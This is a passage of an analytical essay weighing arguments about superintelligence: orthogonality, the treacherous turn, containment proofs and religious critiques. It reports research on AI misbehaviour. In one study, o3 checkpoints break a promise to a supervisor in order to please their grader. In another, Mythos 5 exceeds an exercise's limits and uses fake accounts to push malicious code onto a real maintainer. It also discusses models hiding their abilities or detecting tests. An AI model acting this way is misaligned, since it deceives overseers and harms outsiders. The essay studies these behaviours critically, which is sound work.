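Pinker accepts that goals are separate from intelligence, writing in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He still finds the paperclip story absurd, because he thinks it requires a machine brilliant enough to rearrange matter but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. But the machine could understand what people value without valuing it itself. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually knows exactly what the legislators meant, and that knowledge may even help her find it. Pinker's better objection is that engineers would test a machine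 before giving it power. How much testing would help depends on whether the testers think to try changes that would reveal a wrong goal, such as moving the coin.

### Criticism, trade and the machine's own goal

Forrester thinks the paperclip maximiser is incoherent for a different reason. In *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom*, he objects that Bostrom treats values as goals that someone picks once and then pursues without reconsidering them. He also argues that a machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would not make people into paperclips, because it would have to learn the best existing ideas about how to make things, which include critical discussion and free markets. He cites an essay by Temple that uses squirrels to make the same point.

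This argument is partly persuasive. A machine can't outdo human industry without finding mistakes in its own plans, and it would be foolish to ignore what people know. It would even have to think critically about its goal, for example to decide whether a paperclip too small to hold paper counts. But none of this requires it to ask why it should make paperclips at all.

A mind needs a standard by which to criticise a goal. If the machine judges every proposal by the number of paperclips that will result, it will reject the proposal to care about something else, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky makes the point with an imaginary pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it, and his refusal would not be a failure to think critically.

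A follower of Popper can answer that criticism doesn't need a fixed standard, since people often improve their ideas by noticing that two of them conflict. Forrester remarks that people have plenty of internal conflicts. Someone who wants to be both rich and honest can use either wish to question the other. A machine with one final goal has no other goal to question it with, so the argument depends partly on whether a very capable mind could have only one, and Forrester hasn't shown that it couldn't.

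The argument from trade has a similar gap. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. He compared trading only with not trading, but a powerful machine could also steal. Suppose a woman's work is worth 1,000 paperclips a year to the machine, while the land and energy that keep her alive would yield 5,000. Trading with her is better for the machine than ignoring her, but taking her land is better still, unless she or someone else can inflict losses that outweigh the gain. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but tractors and lorries did the same work more cheaply, so it no longer paid to feed as many.

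The historical evidence for Forrester's view is also mixed. Eighteenth-century Britain had the Royal Society, a lively press and unusually free markets, but its ships carried more than two million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Public argument helped to end that trade in 1807, but it took a very long time, and the campaigners were appealing to readers who already cared, at least a little, about human suffering.

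### Artificial people

Deutsch's objection is more fundamental, because he thinks an AGI would be a person. In the 2024 interview with Naval, he said an AGI would want to live and to use its creativity on problems it liked. He said the computer it ran on should belong to it, since otherwise it would be a slave that didn't own its body. If it wanted to copy itself, it would have to buy or earn another computer. He thought people could adapt the laws on property and voting to such beings "with a bit of goodwill".

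On this view, nobody can install values in an AGI. Deutsch said that learning "has to be a creative act in the mind of the recipient", for children and adults alike. Speaking about schools, he added that teaching obedience suppresses creativity, and that a generation that fully absorbed existing ideas could never improve on them. If AGIs are people, the same should apply to them. An engineer who permanently fixed an AGI's goals would have damaged the ability that made it an AGI, so its makers would have to teach it and argue with it instead.

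If Deutsch is right, any AGI could reject the goal of making paperclips, but it could reject kindness too. Deutsch imagined a good school promising that its pupils would all turn out radically different from one another, and he hoped and expected that they would all be nice as well. There are good reasons to expect this of children, who inherit some capacity for sympathy and spend years depending on other people. Deutsch described a child as a universal mind "trying to integrate itself into our culture". An AGI might try to do so too, but being universal wouldn't be enough to make it try.

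Deutsch could save his theory by refusing to call a machine an AGI if it never reconsidered its goal, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

### Facts that would have to move a machine

Forrester complains that Bostrom never mentions objective moral standards. This complaint depends on moral realism, the view that some moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards this view. If it is true, a machine could in principle discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong, much as it could discover a fact about prime numbers. If there are no such moral facts, people could tell the machine that they hated its goal, but not that the goal was mistaken.

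Moral realism isn't enough to make the machine stop. The machine must also be able to discover the moral facts by reasoning, and it must want something different once it knows them. Philosophers disagree about whether moral knowledge always has this effect. In 2014 Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust reported a survey of American professors in which specialists in ethics were more likely than others to call eating meat wrong, but not detectably less likely to have eaten it at their previous evening meal. A machine might not be weak-willed, as people often are, but it could still ignore what it had learned if it had no interest in being good.

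The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday, though he knows the agony would hurt as much as on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man might still be excellent at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means only that sort of skill. Deutsch uses the word more broadly, to include the ability to see what is wrong with the preference. Bostrom and Deutsch could therefore agree about everything the man does and still disagree about how intelligent he is.

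Deutsch also told Naval that "All evils are due to lack of knowledge." This could mean that the paperclip maximiser would stop if it understood what it was doing. It could also mean that its makers didn't know how to build a better machine, which would be true even if the machine understood everything and never changed. Only the first reading offers any protection, and that protection might take a long time to arrive. By Deutsch's account, people left their capacity for science unused for almost all of their existence. A machine that could correct its goal might not do so until humanity was gone.

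### Models that try to please the grader

When engineers train language models by reinforcement learning, an automatic grader usually scores the answers. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call the second reward-seeking. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

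Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believed. They made up thousands of memos, news articles and blog posts about the preferences of the grader and of someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership, and trained a copy of the model on them. They trained another copy on documents in which the two had swapped preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't just imitate what they had read. If *f* is some behaviour, *G* the grader and *D* the developers, the measure is

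$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where *R* is how often the model does *f*. The first term is for the copy that believes the grader wants *f* and the developers don't, and the second is for the copy that believes the reverse. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers needed this pair of opposed beliefs because a simpler design had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then given it documents about a fictional European law on coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it followed the law.

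They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed it to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when those beliefs were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader over harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices between users, the leadership and European law changed much less.

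In one example the researchers selected, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the grader would only run tests on the code, made the promise, and broke it. We would expect this from the reply to Pinker, since the model knew what its developers wanted and did something else.

The results are some evidence against the view that goals improve with ability, because the later versions were presumably better at their tasks and gave more weight to the grader. But they had also had more of the training that could produce reward-seeking, and the study can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of greater ability. It also covers only one training run and mostly short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find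 it. That could be because Olmo's training was different, or because the method needs a lot of adjustment for each new model, as Højmark and colleagues warn.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to explain such trends more generally in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their mathematical framework describes which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model has 10,000 practice runs. If they all involve one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over a thousand tasks, the same trick can earn a reward only ten times, while working out what the grader wants can still earn one 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model,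 in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

Honestly trying to help the user also works on all thousand tasks, so variety alone doesn't make a model more likely to aim at pleasing the grader than at helping the user. A model that aims to please the grader scores higher than an honest one when it exploits the grader's mistakes, but if the grader makes none, the two score the same. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related goals plausible.

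None of these explanations needs the concept of superintelligence. The program that ran past the coin had the wrong goal because of how it was trained, and so, in a sense, did the late version of o3. Greater intelligence affects whether people can detect and correct a wrong goal. The coin program's makers could retrain it, but Bostrom's machine would prevent that. A much more capable model might also notice that someone had planted false beliefs in it and hide its real preferences, in which case Højmark and colleagues' method would fail when people most needed it.

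Researchers could still test a modest version of Forrester's claim by comparing current models that differ in ability but have had the same reinforcement learning on the same tasks. If intelligence tends to correct goals, the more able models should side with the grader less often. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with any result, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

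## The treacherous turn and the comparison with belief in God

If a model can tell that researchers are testing it, its good behaviour in their tests may reveal very little about how it will behave elsewhere. Bostrom described a scenario of this kind in his 2014 book and called it the treacherous turn. An AI has goals that conflict with people's, but it is still weak, and its makers keep it in a closed test environment, or "box". It works out that they will release it if it seems friendly and will alter it or switch it off if it doesn't. It therefore behaves well until it is "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual", and then pursues its own goals.

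Bostrom was answering people who proposed to test a machine thoroughly before releasing it. He inferred that a system's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. Similarly, a clerk who plans to rob the bank behaves as well as an honest one until someone gives him the keys to the vault.

How poor the evidence is depends on what the testers believed beforehand. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that a machine is friendly, a 40 per cent chance that it is hostile and doesn't hide it, and a 10 per cent chance that it is hostile and pretending. Friendly machines and pretenders pass every test, while an openly hostile machine passes each test half the time. If the machine passes ten tests in a row, the testers can almost rule out open hostility, because an openly hostile machine would do that about once in a thousand attempts. The chance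 that it is friendly rises to 83 per cent, but the chance that it is pretending also rises, to 17 per cent. A thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly change either figure.

The tests were still worth doing, because they cut the total risk from 50 to 17 per cent. To cut it further, the testers need a test on which friendly machines behave differently from machines that only pretend to be friendly.

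Pretending also makes sense only for a machine that wants something it can't get during the test, understands that people are judging it, and expects a better chance later. A chess program meets none of these conditions. A machine that expects its makers to replace it next month has a reason to act now, even if it will probably fail.

### Danaher's parallel

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's reply with one that some religious philosophers give to the problem of evil. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would presumably allow suffering only when some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Nobody can think of a good that requires the deer's pain, so Rowe concluded that there probably isn't one, and that this is evidence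 against God's existence.

Sceptical theists reject Rowe's inference. They say people know only some of the goods and evils there are, and have no reason to think these are typical of the rest. God might allow evil for a reason people couldn't grasp, so their failure to find one proves very little.

| Step | Sceptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A supremely powerful and good God exists | A superintelligence may destroy humanity |
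| Objection | Some suffering seems pointless | The machine seems safe in every test |
| Inference | It probably is pointless | It probably is safe |
| Reply | God may have reasons beyond human understanding | The machine may be pretending, as part of a plan that people can't see |

Danaher notes three differences. God is supposed to be as intelligent and powerful as anything could be, whereas a superintelligence only has to exceed people by a wide margin. God is also supposed to have made the whole world, so everything in it is evidence about him, which isn't true of a machine. And theists refuse to infer real evil from apparent evil, while Bostrom refuses to infer real safety from apparent safety.

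Critics of sceptical theism say that it would leave believers unable to act. In their example, someone walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Almost anyone would free the child and call an ambulance, but a consistent sceptical theist has to admit that the child's suffering may serve some greater good, which a rescue would prevent. The critics think the child should be rescued, and they want theists to give up a reply that puts this in doubt.

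Danaher sees a similar problem with the treacherous turn. Bostrom allowed that a machine might deliberately fail tests to hide its abilities. If so, any existing system might be doing the same, and Danaher asks whether Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could already be biding its time. He draws two opposite conclusions without choosing between them. If this suspicion is absurd, Bostrom should drop or revise the idea. If it is reasonable, people should worry even more than Bostrom does, shut down all AI research and hope it isn't too late.

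Both conclusions depend on treating a bare possibility as a serious risk. Watson could search for answers to quiz questions, but its engineers had no reason to think it could form a plan about its own future, so the chance that it was hiding one was negligible. People can ignore that possibility and still worry about a later system that makes plans and knows when people are testing it. Danaher's complaint about low standards of argument is fair to make against anyone who won't say how likely a system is to be pretending.

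He also compares Bostrom's argument to David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves the sun will rise tomorrow. This comparison is weaker because Hume's doubt applies to everything anyone has ever observed, whereas Bostrom's concerns a machine that, unlike the sun, may have something to gain by seeming reliable. Tax inspectors visit a restaurant without warning because the owner has a reason to keep tidy books when he expects them, not because they are sceptical about the future in general.

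The parallel with God is also weak in the simplest version of Bostrom's scenario. Sceptical theists say that God's reasons may be beyond human understanding, but the machine pretends for a reason that is easy to understand, which is to get out of the box. The parallel is stronger when people defend the fear of such a machine by saying that nobody could follow its plans. Danaher quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who asks how anyone could understand a machine that thinks "in dimensions you can't conceive of". This defence resembles sceptical theism and is open to Deutsch's charge of appealing to the supernatural.

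### What could count against the fear

Popper would have been suspicious of the treacherous turn, because it treats a machine that misbehaves as dangerous but allows that one that behaves well may also be dangerous and clever enough to hide it. He made a similar objection to Adler's psychology, which could explain both a man who drowned a child and a man who tried to save one.

Under probability theory, however, good and bad behaviour can't both be evidence of danger. If misbehaviour would raise the probability of danger, good behaviour must lower it, at least slightly. In the example above, ten passed tests made pretence more likely but cut the total risk by two-thirds. Becoming more afraid of a machine after every result, good or bad, is a mistake, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it.

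The claim that a machine will betray us one day can't be refuted on any particular date. A more useful claim, because it can be tested, is that the machine behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test could not have revealed this, but researchers found the excess by putting measuring equipment in moving cars. People also behave differently when others are watching, and psychologists study this without assuming that human motives are unknowable.

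Researchers can copy a program, return it to an earlier moment, change one fact and run it again, which nobody can do with God or a bank clerk. They can also look inside it. Schut and colleagues found chess concepts in the numbers of AlphaZero's network, and other researchers look for patterns that accompany deception in language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in a list of its work that in December 2025 it published the results of a game designed to test ten methods for detecting models that hide their abilities.

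Bostrom expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to foresee such inspection and disguise its thoughts. He allowed for a short period between the machine first thinking of deceiving people and hiding that thought. But if abilities grow gradually over many models, some models should be able to think of deception but be bad at it, and researchers should catch them. Finding clumsy deceivers would support Bostrom's view of the incentives and count against his fear that the first deceiver would hide itself almost at once. If researchers found none, the result would be harder to interpret, because the models could be either honest or already good at hiding their deception.

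### Why Mythos 5 attacked an outsider

In July 2026 the institute asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a security exercise. The model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

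The model had described the maintainer as a "persona" invented for the exercise. If it really believed this and acted on it, the attack resulted from a factual mistake, and better information should have prevented it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue its task, and separately asked it what it thought of the situation. With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but even with all sixteen it went on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section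 telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in only three of 25 runs.

So a simple mistake about the maintainer doesn't explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion it needed influenced how it treated the evidence. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the view that the maintainer wasn't real. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them either.

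Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured whatever reasoning let the model finish its tasks. They call their evidence for this indirect, because they don't know the details of the training. They also had to rely heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

The incident wasn't a treacherous turn, because the researchers didn't find a long-term plan and the model didn't wait until it was strong. But their replays support part of Bostrom's inference, since a model's answers to questions were a poor guide to what it would do in the middle of a task. The replays also show how researchers can explain a machine's behaviour by changing what it knows and seeing whether it acts differently, without supposing that the machine is beyond their understanding.

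A second experiment encountered a difficulty closer to Bostrom's problem. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, tried it in 0.3 per cent of runs and in none, respectively. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how far the newer models are better behaved and how far they are just better at recognising a test.

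At least these models wrote their suspicions down, which a careful pretender presumably wouldn't do. But replays will become less informative if models often recognise them as simulations. In 89 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident because it was so aware of being in a simulation. If future models recognise tests equally well and still behave the same outside them, that will be good evidence against the treacherous turn. Collecting that evidence will require records of what the models do in ordinary use.

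### A theorem about all programs

Other researchers have argued that the problem cannot be solved even in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offers a proof that no procedure can decide whether a superintelligence will harm people. The proof relies on Turing's result about the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding which programs eventually stop.

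1. Suppose someone has a perfect checker. Given any program and any input, it correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, the program never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops. Since no program can do this for every *T*, the perfect checker can't exist.

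The proof is correct, but it has almost nothing to do with intelligence. If we replace the harmful step with printing the word "cat", the same argument proves that nobody can write a perfect detector of programs that print "cat". Alfonseca and colleagues require only that a superintelligent machine be able to imitate a universal Turing machine. A laptop can do that too, apart from its limited memory, so the theorem implies that a laptop can't be contained either.

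The theorem also concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program, while engineers usually need to know only about the one they have built. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a "busy beaver", a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping of any halting machine with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify all busy beavers, and when the paper appeared, mathematicians were still unsure about some forty machines with five states. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and researchers settled every remaining five-state case and checked the proof by computer. They could do this because they were working on particular machines and didn't need a method for all of them.

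A checker can also be cautious and block every program it can't prove harmless. It will never let a harmful program through, though it will block many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues don't count this as containment, because they require the checker to allow everything that is safe. Engineers already prove that some restricted kinds of program are safe, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions would be practical for a machine that people want to use against epidemics or poverty. They may well be right, but that is a judgement about engineering that their theorem doesn't support.

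They also concede that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people open apps every day. They think it isn't obvious that people could be equally relaxed about a superintelligence. Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". Someone who fears a superintelligence needs reasons that don't apply equally to an ordinary computer.

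### Superintelligence as a religion

Danaher was sympathetic and made his comparison to improve Bostrom's argument. Others compare belief in superintelligence to religion to dismiss the whole subject. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, Maciej Cegłowski called the belief "a form of religion" and repeated the joke that it is a "nerd Apocalypse". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises his complaint that the belief promises immortality and a God that people build.

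Cegłowski distinguished two ways of judging a strange but persuasive argument. In his example, reprinted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, people in funny robes come to the door and invite the householder to join a movement that expects a UFO. The householder can take the inside view and examine their arguments, or take the outside view and consider their robes. Cegłowski thought very intelligent people might be especially vulnerable to ideas like superintelligence and especially good at defending them.

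The outside view is useful when someone asks to be believed on trust. If a company director warns of superintelligence and also profits from the excitement, the warning is weaker evidence than it would be from someone with nothing to gain. But an argument that anyone can check is no weaker for coming from the director, just as an evolutionary explanation of the fear of snakes doesn't show that snakes are harmless.

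Cegłowski began the talk with a case in which people did check. In 1945 someone asked whether the first atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The idea was as apocalyptic as anything in Bostrom, but the physicists at Los Alamos didn't dismiss it as religious. As *Superintelligence* explains, they analysed the reaction and found a satisfactory margin of safety, which they could trust because they understood the nuclear physics fairly well. Nobody has equally good laws for predicting what an AI will do, which should make people less confident in predictions of either catastrophe or safety.

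He also criticized what people believe when he called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment". That was largely fair in 2016, when the arguments were mostly about machines that nobody had built. It is no longer true of the whole subject. Researchers still can't experiment on a superintelligence, but they can now test whether a model's actions contradict its statements, or whether it acts in favor of its grader and against its developers.

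The religious comparison also has some force against people who argue that any chance of human extinction, however tiny, outweighs everything else. They reason much like Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should bet on God even if his existence is unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Evidence will hardly ever change their minds, because it rarely brings a probability down to zero. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines a 2010 thought experiment about the aims of a future superintelligence and its debt to older religious arguments. Danaher doesn't read Bostrom as arguing from a tiny probability. He suggests that a risk of 5 or 10 per cent might be high enough to justify concern, and evidence could easily change an estimate of that size.

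In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, the literary scholar James O'Sullivan is more interested in who benefits from the prophecy of superintelligence. He calls it "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". In his account, executives warn of a machine that might destroy humanity, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, and so attract money and avoid ordinary regulation. He argues that governments meanwhile neglect people whom computers already harm, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance.

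This may explain what some executives say. It works less well for the people who signed the petition to prohibit superintelligence, since a ban would stop those executives from building it. O'Sullivan's point about neglected workers concerns priorities, and he could be right even if superintelligence were possible and dangerous. A government can regulate both workplace surveillance and advanced AI, though it may not have the time or the will to do both well.

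Two of his other criticisms do concern the content of the belief. He points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts of dates. He also compares the early literature on superintelligence to the work of medieval theologians, because he finds it clever and elaborate but out of touch with how engineers were building AI. He adds that this literature did clarify questions of control and long-term risk that later informed more practical work on safety.

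Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to the language. At the United Nations that September, President Trump had promoted "super intelligence" as his new name for AI, saying that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha thinks such "mythological language" misdirects public concern and leads to bad law. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had already called intelligence a "suitcase word" because people pack many different mental processes into it.

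The objection is very strong against Trump's usage. Bostrom uses the word to compare a machine with people, and a system can fail that comparison. If every advanced AI is a "super intelligence" by decree, we can no longer learn anything from the word about what a system can do. Trump's usage also makes warnings about superintelligence harder to understand, since a listener may think they refer to the chatbot on her phone.

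Sinha extends the criticism to phrases such as "rogue agency", which news reports have used for programs that broke out of their test environments. Such phrases can mislead people into imagining a resentful mind, but Järviniemi and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on them. Even a reader who attributes no beliefs or motives to Mythos 5 has to explain why it continued the attack in situations where its answers usually described the attack as harmful.
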